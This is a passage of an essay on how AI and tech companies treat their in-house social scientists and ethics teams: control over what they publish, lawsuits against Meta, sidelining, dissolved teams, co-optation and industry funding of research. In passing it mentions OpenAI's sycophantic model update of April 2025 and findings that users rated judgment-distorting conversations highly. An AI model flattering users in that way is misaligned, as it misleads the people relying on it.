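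Altman had already defended the plan after Anthropic mocked it in a Super Bowl commercial. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that he argued advertising brings AI to people who can't afford a subscription, and promised that OpenAI would never interrupt conversations as the commercial suggested. Hitzig accepted that free access mattered. She proposed paying for it with a surcharge on businesses that replace workers with AI, or giving an independent board binding control over the use of conversations for advertising.

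In her essay, she wrote that OpenAI seemed to have "stopped asking the questions" she had joined to help answer. That is a charge about the research agenda, which is difficult to check from outside, and she did not reveal a suppressed study. Resigning won her far more attention than an internal memo would have, but she could only do it once, and she lost the access that had made her worth listening to. She soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that was promoting itself as free of advertising. OpenAI's defenders can point to that move, though it doesn't weaken her argument. Leaving also doesn't free people to disclose everything they know, because confidentiality terms can outlast the job and whistleblower law covers only some disclosures.

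### What Anthropic has let its team publish

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has the best public record of publishing unwelcome findings at an AI developer. Esin Durmus's first paper there warned that chatbots like Claude could give opinions that did not fairly represent views around the world. Using Clio, the team found spam and pornography that the company's safety classifiers had missed. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that users gave higher ratings to some of the conversations most likely to distort their judgment.

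Members of the team say they have had support. McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" that they could be so open about the failings of Anthropic's own systems. Deep Ganguli described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" and said leadership had backed the team "no matter what". Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa both had offers from graduate school at MIT when he was recruiting them, and their main concern was that they might be freer at a university to publish things that made AI companies look bad. He told them that in his experience Anthropic allowed it, even when the findings revealed something the company had to fix.

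The papers are better evidence than the assurances because anyone can read them. But the company had to approve every one, and some embarrassing findings are much easier to approve than others. The Clio paper reported a problem along with the tool that found it and the bans that followed. Anthropic has also published a survey in which job loss is Americans' top-ranked fear about AI, chosen by 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. That result is less embarrassing for the company than it might seem, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been warning of job losses himself.

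The paper by Sharma and colleagues was a harder test because Anthropic had no change to training ready to announce, but the company published the paper anyway. A study showing that a profitable product hurts customers who like it, or a result that angers the government, would be a harder test still. When Field visited, Trump administration officials were already criticising Anthropic, and she thought a particularly unwelcome report could undermine the company's attempts to avoid further conflict with them.

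If no such paper ever appears, outsiders won't know whether the researchers found nothing, never looked, or had their draft refused. A company could make this easier to judge by publishing how many papers it approved, changed, delayed and stopped each year. These figures would give away no secrets and would let people check Ganguli's assurances.

### When research becomes evidence

In 2026, American courts and prosecutors made unwelcome findings much more expensive for companies. A New Mexico jury watched recorded questioning of Mark Zuckerberg about what Meta knew from internal research about young users' bad experiences (Lee, 2026, Associated Press). In March the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia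 Inquirer, 2026).

In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). Later that month, the company agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The privacy group EPIC observed that the states had relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications.

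Haugen thought the March verdicts confirmed what she had been saying since 2021. Meta disagreed with the verdicts, and a spokesperson said in NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026) that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The total in Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (2026) includes a $25 billion penalty from October over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That case was about Facebook's privacy promises rather than research on its users' well-being, and legal experts expect an appeal to reduce the penalty.

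Research matters in such cases because it can show what a company knew. A firm that learns its product is harming people, does nothing and keeps advertising it as safe is in a worse legal position than one that made an honest mistake. AI developers may be more exposed than Meta was. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own answers, and Olson reports that legal experts don't think Section 230 covers those answers.

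Regulators want the documents too. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A company responding to such a request for records could easily end up handing over a social scientist's memo about lonely users.

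An executive might conclude that not commissioning the memo is safer. Vanian (2026) pointed out in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Facebook had hired social scientists partly to show that it took its effects on people seriously, and that their work had become a liability. The National CIO Review warned in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that companies might become less willing to examine harm openly.

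But avoiding research is poor protection. A company can be negligent about a danger it should have discovered, and jurors may not forgive one that deliberately avoided looking. Sattizahn's account of deleted recordings would probably hurt Meta more in court than the survey results. Research can also help a defendant if it shows that the company found and fixed a problem.

Companies may also be tempted to continue the research but involve lawyers to keep it confidential. American law generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but labeling a document privileged doesn't make it so. Zuckerberg's 2021 email is now public even though its subject line included "privileged and confidential".

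The August settlement leaves some room for this. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, according to Tech Policy Press, and will publish summaries of its findings. But the access covers only nonprivileged material (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). If lawyers supervise research as closely as Savage described, the auditor may not see some of the arguments over what to study.

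The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Meta also promised an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, using data from people who consent. If the foundation controls its own publications, its researchers will be freer to publish than Sattizahn was, but they will also be further from the engineers.

There is good evidence that Meta tightened its control of research after the 2021 leak, years before the verdicts. The executives' emails show them choosing the new arrangement, and two researchers have described its effects. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, also said that research teams no longer seemed to have the freedom they once had, according to TechDefused. Publicity prompted the controls, though fear of lawsuits may have kept them in place.

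It is still only a prediction that litigation will make AI developers retreat. OpenAI's reported caution about economic research began before the 2026 verdicts, and Cunningham blamed advocacy rather than legal risk. Some evidence points the other way. In October 2025, two months after a family sued it over their son's suicide, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or emotional attachment, which plaintiffs' lawyers could quote. Anthropic published its study of users' wellbeing in December 2026, after the FTC's demands.

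However, nine months is a short time in which to detect a change. If an AI company did drop a study because of the verdicts, the only sign might be a lawyer suggesting a different research question.

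## How do organisations sideline them?

A company can publish everything its social scientists write and still keep their findings out of its decisions, without forbidding a study or firing anyone. The engineers may be busy, the researchers may have no authority over them, and the launch may come before the results are ready.

Most of the evidence on how organisations sideline embedded social scientists comes from interviews with people in AI ethics or "responsible AI" jobs, who look for bias and other harms in a company's products and try to get them fixed. Some are social scientists, but many are engineers or product managers. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had trained in computer science. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people,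 including four who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight social media and business software companies, conducted between February and July 2023. All three studies were done before OpenAI and Anthropic took their current form, so the findings may not fully apply there.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

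The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study met little open hostility. Product teams usually said they were happy to help. Sam (a pseudonym), who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, recalled that "no one was antagonistic" and that people were just under pressure to get the product out.

Launch deadlines made ethics work hard to prioritise. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time and money for work such as relabelling a biased dataset. They often consulted the ethics workers only after engineers had trained the model, when a serious change would mean missing the date. One interviewee said that sometimes no vice-president would defend a team that was getting in the way of a launch.

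Ethics is also hard to quantify, while companies make decisions using figures such as revenue and monthly users. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Similarly, OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 could easily detect a rise in daily use but not a rise in rare harms.

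Frequent reorganisation was the third barrier. James had three managers in three months. Ethics workers depend on knowing which engineers will listen, and they have to start again when the company moves those engineers elsewhere. Suchman kept losing enthusiastic colleagues this way at Xerox, though there is no sign that anyone there was trying to thwart her.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Frustrated people may have been keener to talk, but many others refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements, and some of them may have had worse stories. The interview with Siva, a director outside the ethics field, is a useful check on this. He said he had never needed the fairness team because his company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias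 in its algorithms.

### Work that leaves the product unchanged

Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate while their daily work goes on much as before.

Suppose a company promises to assess every product for harm. If nobody carries out the assessments, its practice doesn't match its policy. If staff complete every assessment but the company launches exactly what it would have launched anyway, the practice matches the policy but doesn't achieve its purpose. Outsiders will find the second kind of decoupling harder to detect, because the company can point to real staff, meetings and reports.

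Ahlawat and colleagues found a good deal of sidelining. Their interviewees could talk at length about how they identified and measured problems, but often knew little about what product teams then decided. Measuring a bias hardly disrupts a product team's work, but fixing it may mean dropping a feature or delaying a launch. One ethics team got a fairness metric into the company's A/B testing platform, where engineers would see it beside the business figures, but couldn't make anyone act on it. An applied scientist who had three months to work on a major product before its launch summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

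On the five-step scale of influence, these teams reached the second step, measurement, fairly easily, but struggled to reach the third, changing the product. They did best when they could argue that a change was legally required, that it would improve the product, or that the company was in a crisis. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Crises sometimes had lasting effects. One engineer's work on sensitive content during high-risk periods, such as elections, led to a broader project on it.

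Problems that fitted none of these arguments usually had to wait. One engineer wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team thought it affected too few users to serve its main goals. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it clearly hurt the product and carried no near-term legal risk. These companies would probably have given low priority to a finding that a chatbot was isolating a small group of lonely users. The recent lawsuits may have made such findings easier to argue for, if company lawyers let staff put them in writing.

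Ethics workers can lose an argument as part of ordinary bargaining, without being sidelined. Several interviewees thought product managers should have the final say, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness. The applied scientist's team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it followed the more cautious advice on other parts of the system and changed the product accordingly.

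People may also ask for less than they think necessary. Metcalf and colleagues trace this to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley. One is that the most successful people are the most able. Engineers who believe this may trust their own judgment about harms and dismiss a social scientist's concern as unrealistic. Another is that technology can solve social problems, which encourages people to settle a dispute about values with a checklist and treat ethics as finished once they have filled it in. The third is that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics workers who accept this limit their proposals to what they think the market will allow.

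The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it can be said to fit both a company that ignores ethics and one that builds an elaborate tool for it. The point about checklists has some separate support. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they called for involving many kinds of people but mostly gave technical tasks to individual engineers. Few offered any guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation.

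### Who pays for objecting

When a company has no procedure for stopping a harmful product, somebody has to persuade it to stop. Ali and colleagues found that this put the risk on the person who spoke up. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Even when there was no such crisis, ethics workers had to limit their requests to engineers because they needed the engineers' goodwill. Engineers also had reason to avoid trouble because their promotions depended on launches and metrics.

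A required test spreads the risk of objecting to a launch. If a model fails a test it must pass before launch, the person who ran the test only has to report the score. Without a required test, a social scientist who objects has to tell colleagues that their work isn't ready, and she may have to do it again at the next launch.

Some people faced more risk than others. Ayesha, a Black woman with a background in research, observed that the people who cared most about this work often belonged to groups that face discrimination. She felt obliged to speak up about harm, and then to stay gracious when colleagues harshly criticised her. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google over a dispute about publication.

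The sociologist Alex Hanna, who had worked on Gebru's team, resigned from Google in February 2022 and joined the research institute Gebru had founded. In her farewell essay, Hanna argued that the problem lay in how Google was organised, not only in the behaviour of a few managers. She drew on the sociologist Victor Ray's theory of racialised organisations. Ray argues that organisations can give some racial groups more control over their work than others, treat whiteness as a credential, and apply their formal rules unevenly. For example, a company might have one complaints procedure for all staff but take it seriously mainly when white employees use it.

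Hanna recalled that Google Research had so few Black women that managers couldn't report those women's dissatisfaction without risking identifying them. Protecting their anonymity was reasonable, but it meant that a company that took figures seriously reported no separate figure for the group with perhaps the most to complain about.

Her essay can't separate the effect of race from those of seniority, subject matter and her team's long conflict with management. Ali and colleagues' interviews are consistent with her account, but there are few of them. A better test would be to compare what happened to similar recommendations from people of different races and ranks. A company could do this with its own records, though it would need to protect the people in them.

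### What newer studies confirm and correct

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and found progress. Specialised jobs have become more common since 2023, more companies routinely test for unfairness, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

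Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams still have too few people and too little time. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance and health care found further cases of decoupling, in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

The evidence is weaker than the number of papers makes it seem, because many used similar interviews and the reviewers had written some of the papers themselves. Only three studies observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews reveal frustration well, but they are a poor way to measure how often recommendations succeed.

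Ali and colleagues' interviewees had mostly heard polite agreement, but observation has corrected that impression. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on governance and project meetings that its researchers observed at one organisation in 2023. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but the more pressing problem was that many practitioners felt the process had little to do with them and resisted it. People may well agree with an ethics worker in conversation and then decide that her advice applies to somebody else's model.

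Product managers don't necessarily feel as powerful as they seem in the earlier studies. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) drew on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management and related jobs. They saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers", and the sense that many people shared responsibility held them back from acting. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely when leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, though such companies may differ in other ways that partly explain this. If ethics workers leave the decision to product managers, and product managers don't think it is theirs to make, a product can launch without anyone having seriously considered stopping it.

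Little of this research comes from inside today's leading AI laboratories. The closest evidence is Field's profile of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. The team wants its findings to be used more, which resembles the pattern in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, though in a friendlier setting.

### The teams that companies dissolved

Since 2022, several technology companies have broken up or merged teams that studied or shaped the effects of their products. Most of these teams mixed engineers with ethicists or other specialists, and few of their members were social scientists.

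| Team | What happened | Size | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Disbanded, September 2022 | About two dozen | Teams for specific issues work better than one central team |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Laid off, November 2022 | Unclear | Part of mass layoffs |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Cut in October 2022, eliminated in March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, later about 7 | The work was moving into product teams |
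| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Broken up, October 2024 | Unclear | Its leader was leaving and other teams would take over |
| OpenAI, Model Behavior | Merged into the post-training team, late summer 2025 | About 14 | To bring it closer to model development |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Broken up, February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Routine reorganisation |
| Anthropic, Societal Impacts | Merged into the Anthropic Institute, March 2026 | 9 in December 2025 | To tell the public what the company learns |

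Twitter eliminated its team in the layoffs that followed Elon Musk's takeover. Business Insider, citing Wired, reported that the team's members had rushed to publish their research beforehand because they expected to lose their jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, later told Wired that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" (reproduced in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). Anthropic, by contrast, put a co-founder in charge of its team.

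Meta set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, and the team once advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer. Meta was cutting costs when it disbanded the team. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that the company expected to reassign most of the members but didn't guarantee all of them a job. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals but preferred to assign teams to specific issues, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

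The Microsoft case is the best documented, because someone gave Platformer a recording of a meeting. The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply principles written by the company's Office of Responsible AI, which many designers found too abstract. When Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told its members that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He assured them that the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of its energy going into the product teams. Five months later Microsoft eliminated the remaining team.

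Meanwhile, Microsoft had launched Bing Image Creator in some countries. The team had warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists almost perfectly, and had suggested blocking their names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft didn't do this. The company said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, but without a list of the modifications we can't tell how much effect the memo had.

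At OpenAI, work has passed from one short-lived team to another. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, the company moved the economists on his AGI Readiness team under its chief economist and spread the rest of the team across the company. He arranged for some of its projects to go to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI broke up sixteen months later. Such reorganisation is the third barrier that Ali and colleagues described, and it can do damage even when each move is sensible.

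### Does spreading people out give them more influence?

Microsoft told its critics that it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reported the same defence. It is worth taking seriously because central teams can be badly isolated. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about their employers' responsible AI teams, and only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. Ethics workers also said that they did best when they got involved in a project early, which is easier for someone who already works on it.

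The argument is strongest for OpenAI's Model Behavior team. Its members objected to the sycophantic update in April 2025 from outside the group that trained it. In post-training, they are much closer to the choice of example answers and reward signals, where they could prevent such a problem instead of objecting to the result.

But someone who joins a product team usually gets a manager whose success depends on launching that product. She may hear about problems sooner but find it harder to insist that they be fixed. She also loses colleagues who do the same work, so there may be no one left to notice when several products share a fault. Montgomery weakened Microsoft's case by saying that the company was moving people because it wanted to go faster. The move may still have given them more influence, but he didn't give that as the reason.

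Companies could settle much of this with records they probably already have. They could count how many recommendations the staff made in the year before and the year after the move, and how many changed a product or delayed a launch. The count should be weighted by importance, since ten small fixes don't make up for one ignored warning. Companies could also check whether the people who moved were still doing the same work a year later, or had gradually become ordinary product staff.

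A fairer test would move staff into some product teams several months before others, choosing the order at random, and compare the results. James complained that managers already treated the organisation chart like something to A/B test. If they do, they could also measure whether the changes reduce harm to users.

For OpenAI, the useful evidence would be a case where former Model Behavior staff objected to a model users liked and got it retrained. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't clear evidence of this, because the model had also done poorly on tests and it isn't clear whether any of the researchers who objected came from Model Behavior.

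### Signs of sidelining

Late invitations are the easiest sign of sidelining to check. If a social scientist first sees a product after engineers have trained the model and executives have announced the launch date, she can suggest a warning label or a blocked phrase, but hardly a different product. One late invitation may be an accident, but a company that has a review process and still repeatedly calls in its reviewers in the last month before launch has decided to limit what they can change.

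Who can stop a launch matters as much. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes asking every AI developer who can stop a system, rather than only recommend a delay, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. It draws a comparison with a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown. Under OpenAI's published framework for dangerous capabilities, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes every final decision on deployment.

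That arrangement has the advantage of making one person responsible, and a company that gave every researcher a veto might release very little. An adviser has real power if the chief executive nearly always follows their recommendations, so it helps to know how often he overrules the group and whether he has to write down why. Social scientists are usually even further from the decision. If they have no vote and nobody on the advisory group presents their findings, their work can affect a launch only when someone else decides to raise it.

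Finally, a finding may have no owner. For example, a researcher reports that some users are becoming isolated, and everyone at the meeting agrees that this is worrying, but each team assumes that another will deal with it. Formal rank doesn't prevent this, as Rabinow's standoff with the biologists over security at SynBERC showed. A researcher can check for this problem by asking who has to respond to her report, and by when. If a named engineer rejects it in writing, he has at least considered it, and she can argue with his reasons. If nobody has to respond, the report can sit in a shared folder without anyone acting on it.

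## How can co-optation be told apart from reasonable compromise?

Co-optation is hard to tell apart from reasonable compromise because both can involve the same concessions. A social scientist might drop a question that worries the lawyers and soften a chart for the product team, and each concession may seem sensible when she makes it. If she has been co-opted, she may therefore think she is doing well, whereas a social scientist whom the company sidelines usually knows it because nobody answers her reports.

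The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or survival. The book is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South.

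The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to a powerful lobby of better-off farmers. These groups could have fought the agency in Congress, but they defended it instead, which helped to protect its electricity business. They also changed the agency. Its agricultural staff came to represent the colleges within it, and the TVA opposed other federal programmes for poorer farmers and gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs public.

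Ordinary farmers in the TVA's local associations got much less. They helped carry out the programme and shared responsibility for it, but had little say in its content. Selznick called this formal co-optation, and used "informal co-optation" for sharing real power with people who could harm the organisation. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight on New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination", so the bargain with the farm groups may explain only part of how the TVA took shape.

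People now mostly use "co-optation" to mean the taming of critics, and forget that the critics may change the organisation too. Which happens probably depends on what a critic who joins could do to the organisation from outside. A famous economist with a university chair to return to has some bargaining power, because she could embarrass an AI developer by leaving. A researcher whose departure nobody outside would notice may end up like the farmers in the local associations, who had plenty of work but no say.

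### Anthropology as a brand

A company can benefit from employing an anthropologist even if it ignores everything she finds. In 1991 the New York Times reported that corporations had begun to hire anthropologists. Business Week followed that year with "Studying the Natives on the Shop Floor", and magazines were still presenting the subject as news fifteen years later. Suchman, one of these corporate anthropologists, argues that her discipline had become a brand. Its name suggested that a company understood its customers unusually well. Anthropologists also made a good story because readers expected to find them in remote villages rather than offices.

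Suchman had argued that Xerox should stop selling machines as though nobody needed to learn to use them. This criticism didn't fit Business Week's 2006 article "The Science of Desire", which described anthropology as a better kind of market research that helped companies discover customers' "unarticulated desires".

She puts some of the blame on her own group at PARC, not only on employers and journalists. The group had promoted fieldwork as more valuable than market research, and it felt some pressure to live up to its press coverage. Computer scientists who saw the group coming down the hall joked "Here come the anthropologists!", and its members responded by having satin gang jackets made with the group's name on them. PARC's reputation also helped them get their first meeting with senior managers at the California Department of Transportation, where they did some of their best work.

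AI developers now get similar coverage for hiring philosophers and economists. In July 2026 Anthropic went further and put the critical questions into its advertising. Tiku describes a commercial that opens on a burning house while recorded voices, apparently of real users, ask whether they can trust AI and what work would mean if it took almost all the jobs. Anthropic pays people to study such questions, but the commercial may win the company goodwill regardless of what they find.

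Suchman compares corporate anthropologists with reporters who travel with an army. The reporters see far more than they could from home, and may find it harder to criticise the soldiers around them. Yet the army doesn't usually pay them, and most people would regard a reporter on its payroll as a press officer. Suchman considers the source of anthropologists' pay "perhaps the critical question", though she doesn't assume that those in industry must become the equivalent of press officers.

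### Could a team be only for show?

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when they think it employs ethicists or social scientists mainly to look responsible. The accusation is hard to answer, because a company would publicise a sincere team too. It is easier to test if we ask how a company that cared only about appearances would behave. Such a company would have little use for work that outsiders never see, and no reason to let engineers spend time on the findings. It would keep sensitive data away from the team, since the data might leak, and would avoid publishing problems it hadn't solved.

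Anthropic's Societal Impacts team doesn't fit the description of a co-opted team. Its findings have led the company to ban spam accounts and change Claude's training, and it helped publish an embarrassing study when Anthropic had no fix ready. Anthropic has also released a dataset about the use of Claude, so outsiders can look for some of what the team missed. The team's high salaries are weaker evidence, because they are small compared with what a large company might spend on advertising.

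A weaker version of the accusation is harder to dismiss. A team can do honest work on small problems while its existence reassures the public about large ones. Making Claude less sycophantic when people ask about their boyfriends has no bearing on whether Anthropic should be building more capable models so quickly. But someone who reads a friendly profile of the team may come away trusting the company on both, even if the researchers have done nothing wrong.

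*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "performative collaboration" for joint projects that serve a company's practical goals more than they serve good research, and compares them to greenwashing. One of its examples is Social Science One, through which Facebook promised data to academics after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The academics waited almost two years for the data, and several papers had appeared before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Facebook omitted them on purpose, but it had already received credit for cooperating.

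### The money on offer in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend an initial $200 million on research into AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The company gave few details at first (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, Associated Press). Anthropic and Google were also recruiting leading economists, while the Trump administration was cutting federal funding for the social sciences.

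Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, was wary of the offer. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), she described the social sciences as "funding-starved" and asked what they would lose by accepting the money. Her work with Bak-Coleman suggests her concern is that a funder can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by choosing researchers whose questions and methods already suit it.

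The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the sociologist James Evans and the political scientist Henry Farrell made a broader argument in the New York Times that September. They wrote that the social sciences grew up partly to explain what the Industrial Revolution was doing to people, and that society needed the same kind of explanation now. But social scientists were leaving universities for AI firms whose research might favor the ambitions of the people building AI over the public interest. The three writers warned that a world with industry money and no National Science Foundation money for social science "will skew public debate" (quoted on Mastodon by Matias, 2026).

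Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, grants that some people at the laboratories care about the public interest. The article's complaint was that the laboratories are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Speaking only for himself, he adds that he suspects some executives want to make an unpopular technology easier to accept. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, but the article's complaint can be checked against what Anthropic has offered to fund.

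Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) has five priorities, which cover much less than social science as a whole: AI in workplaces, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's gains, and public investment. Some of the research it invites could produce results that AI companies would dislike, including studies of who would bear the cost of taxing AI-driven returns and experiments comparing AI systems designed with workers against ones imposed from above. But all five priorities are about preparing for disruption or sharing the gains, and none is about whether companies should introduce AI more slowly or whether a few developers will become too powerful. Farrell and his co-authors are largely right about the emphasis, although Anthropic also welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities.

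The size of the grants matters too. Anthropic used to offer awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for research on AI's economic effects. The new fund will mostly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million, and none costing less than $1 million. At $5 million to $30 million each, $200 million would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. The company says it found many small grants hard to manage, and large trials of income support do cost a lot. But an anthropologist who wants to spend a year in one call centre doesn't need $5 million, and she also can't apply without an institution.

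Hiring economists raises a related worry. Tiku reports that the three professors who joined Google and Anthropic, Alexander Imas, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, had all published research on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. That doesn't mean they ignored its harms, and Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying AI's effects on workers, expects them to push their employers to release more data. Stephen Casper of Harvard, who has promised never to work for a big technology company, thinks the prospect of such jobs affects people who haven't been offered one. He told Tiku that most people on the floor where he used to work at MIT could imagine joining Anthropic someday, which may make them careful about what they study and recommend.

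### How honest research can still mislead

Suppose a product slowly harms some of its users, and 100 researchers study it. Half follow users for years and find the harm 60 percent of the time. The other half run experiments lasting a few weeks and find it 20 percent of the time. If everyone completes one study, 40 of the 100 studies report harm.

Now the company funds only the researchers who run short experiments, and each of them completes three studies instead of one. The field produces 200 studies, of which 60 report harm, so the share reporting harm falls from 40 to 30 percent. If universities then hire new researchers in proportion to the papers each method produces, three-quarters of the next 100 will run short experiments. If the company funds this group the same way, the share falls to 24 percent, even though nobody has faked a result and the company has never asked to see a draft.

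Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in their field as a result. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

Companies can also fund accurate research on other causes of the harms linked to their products. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos really are harmful, so the studies could be sound and still draw attention away from sugar and cigarettes. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla, 2020) compares how technology and tobacco companies fund academics.

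There is now some evidence of a similar pattern in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff, or received funding from them. Only 20 percent of the papers disclosed any tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of industry funding and collaboration.

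Ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring studies of users' mistakes, but the figures can't show whether companies steered researchers towards that subject or supported people who already studied it. The definition of a tie is also broad, since one co-author's earlier collaboration is enough to count the whole paper.

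AI research could develop differently. Many AI researchers are openly worried about the technology, and the recent experiment in which people gave up AI assistants found a harm within two weeks. But all the conditions for industrial selection are present when public money is scarce and a few companies can pay for very large studies.

### The case for taking the job or the grant

Insiders can reply that only they have the data. Outsiders agree that this is a problem. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's survey of its members, found that 72 percent of independent AI researchers considered developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The coalition's members may be more likely than most to complain, but outsiders could hardly have done Anthropic's study of relationship advice without the company's data. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor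 and colleagues also reject a complete separation between companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data and can help get their findings used in products.

The companies create much of this shortage, though, by deciding what to release. An insider who defends her job on these grounds should be trying to get outsiders better access, even if they then contradict her.

Researchers who need money can rightly say that one person's refusal of a company grant won't bring federal funding back, and a study of income support may be well worth doing whoever pays for it. The terms of a grant can also help a little to protect independence. OpenAI opened a $5 million programme of research on teenagers and AI in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI scores proposals partly on "independence and credibility", including whether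 they could produce trustworthy findings that are unfavourable to AI companies. The criterion is sensible, but OpenAI still decides which proposals to fund.

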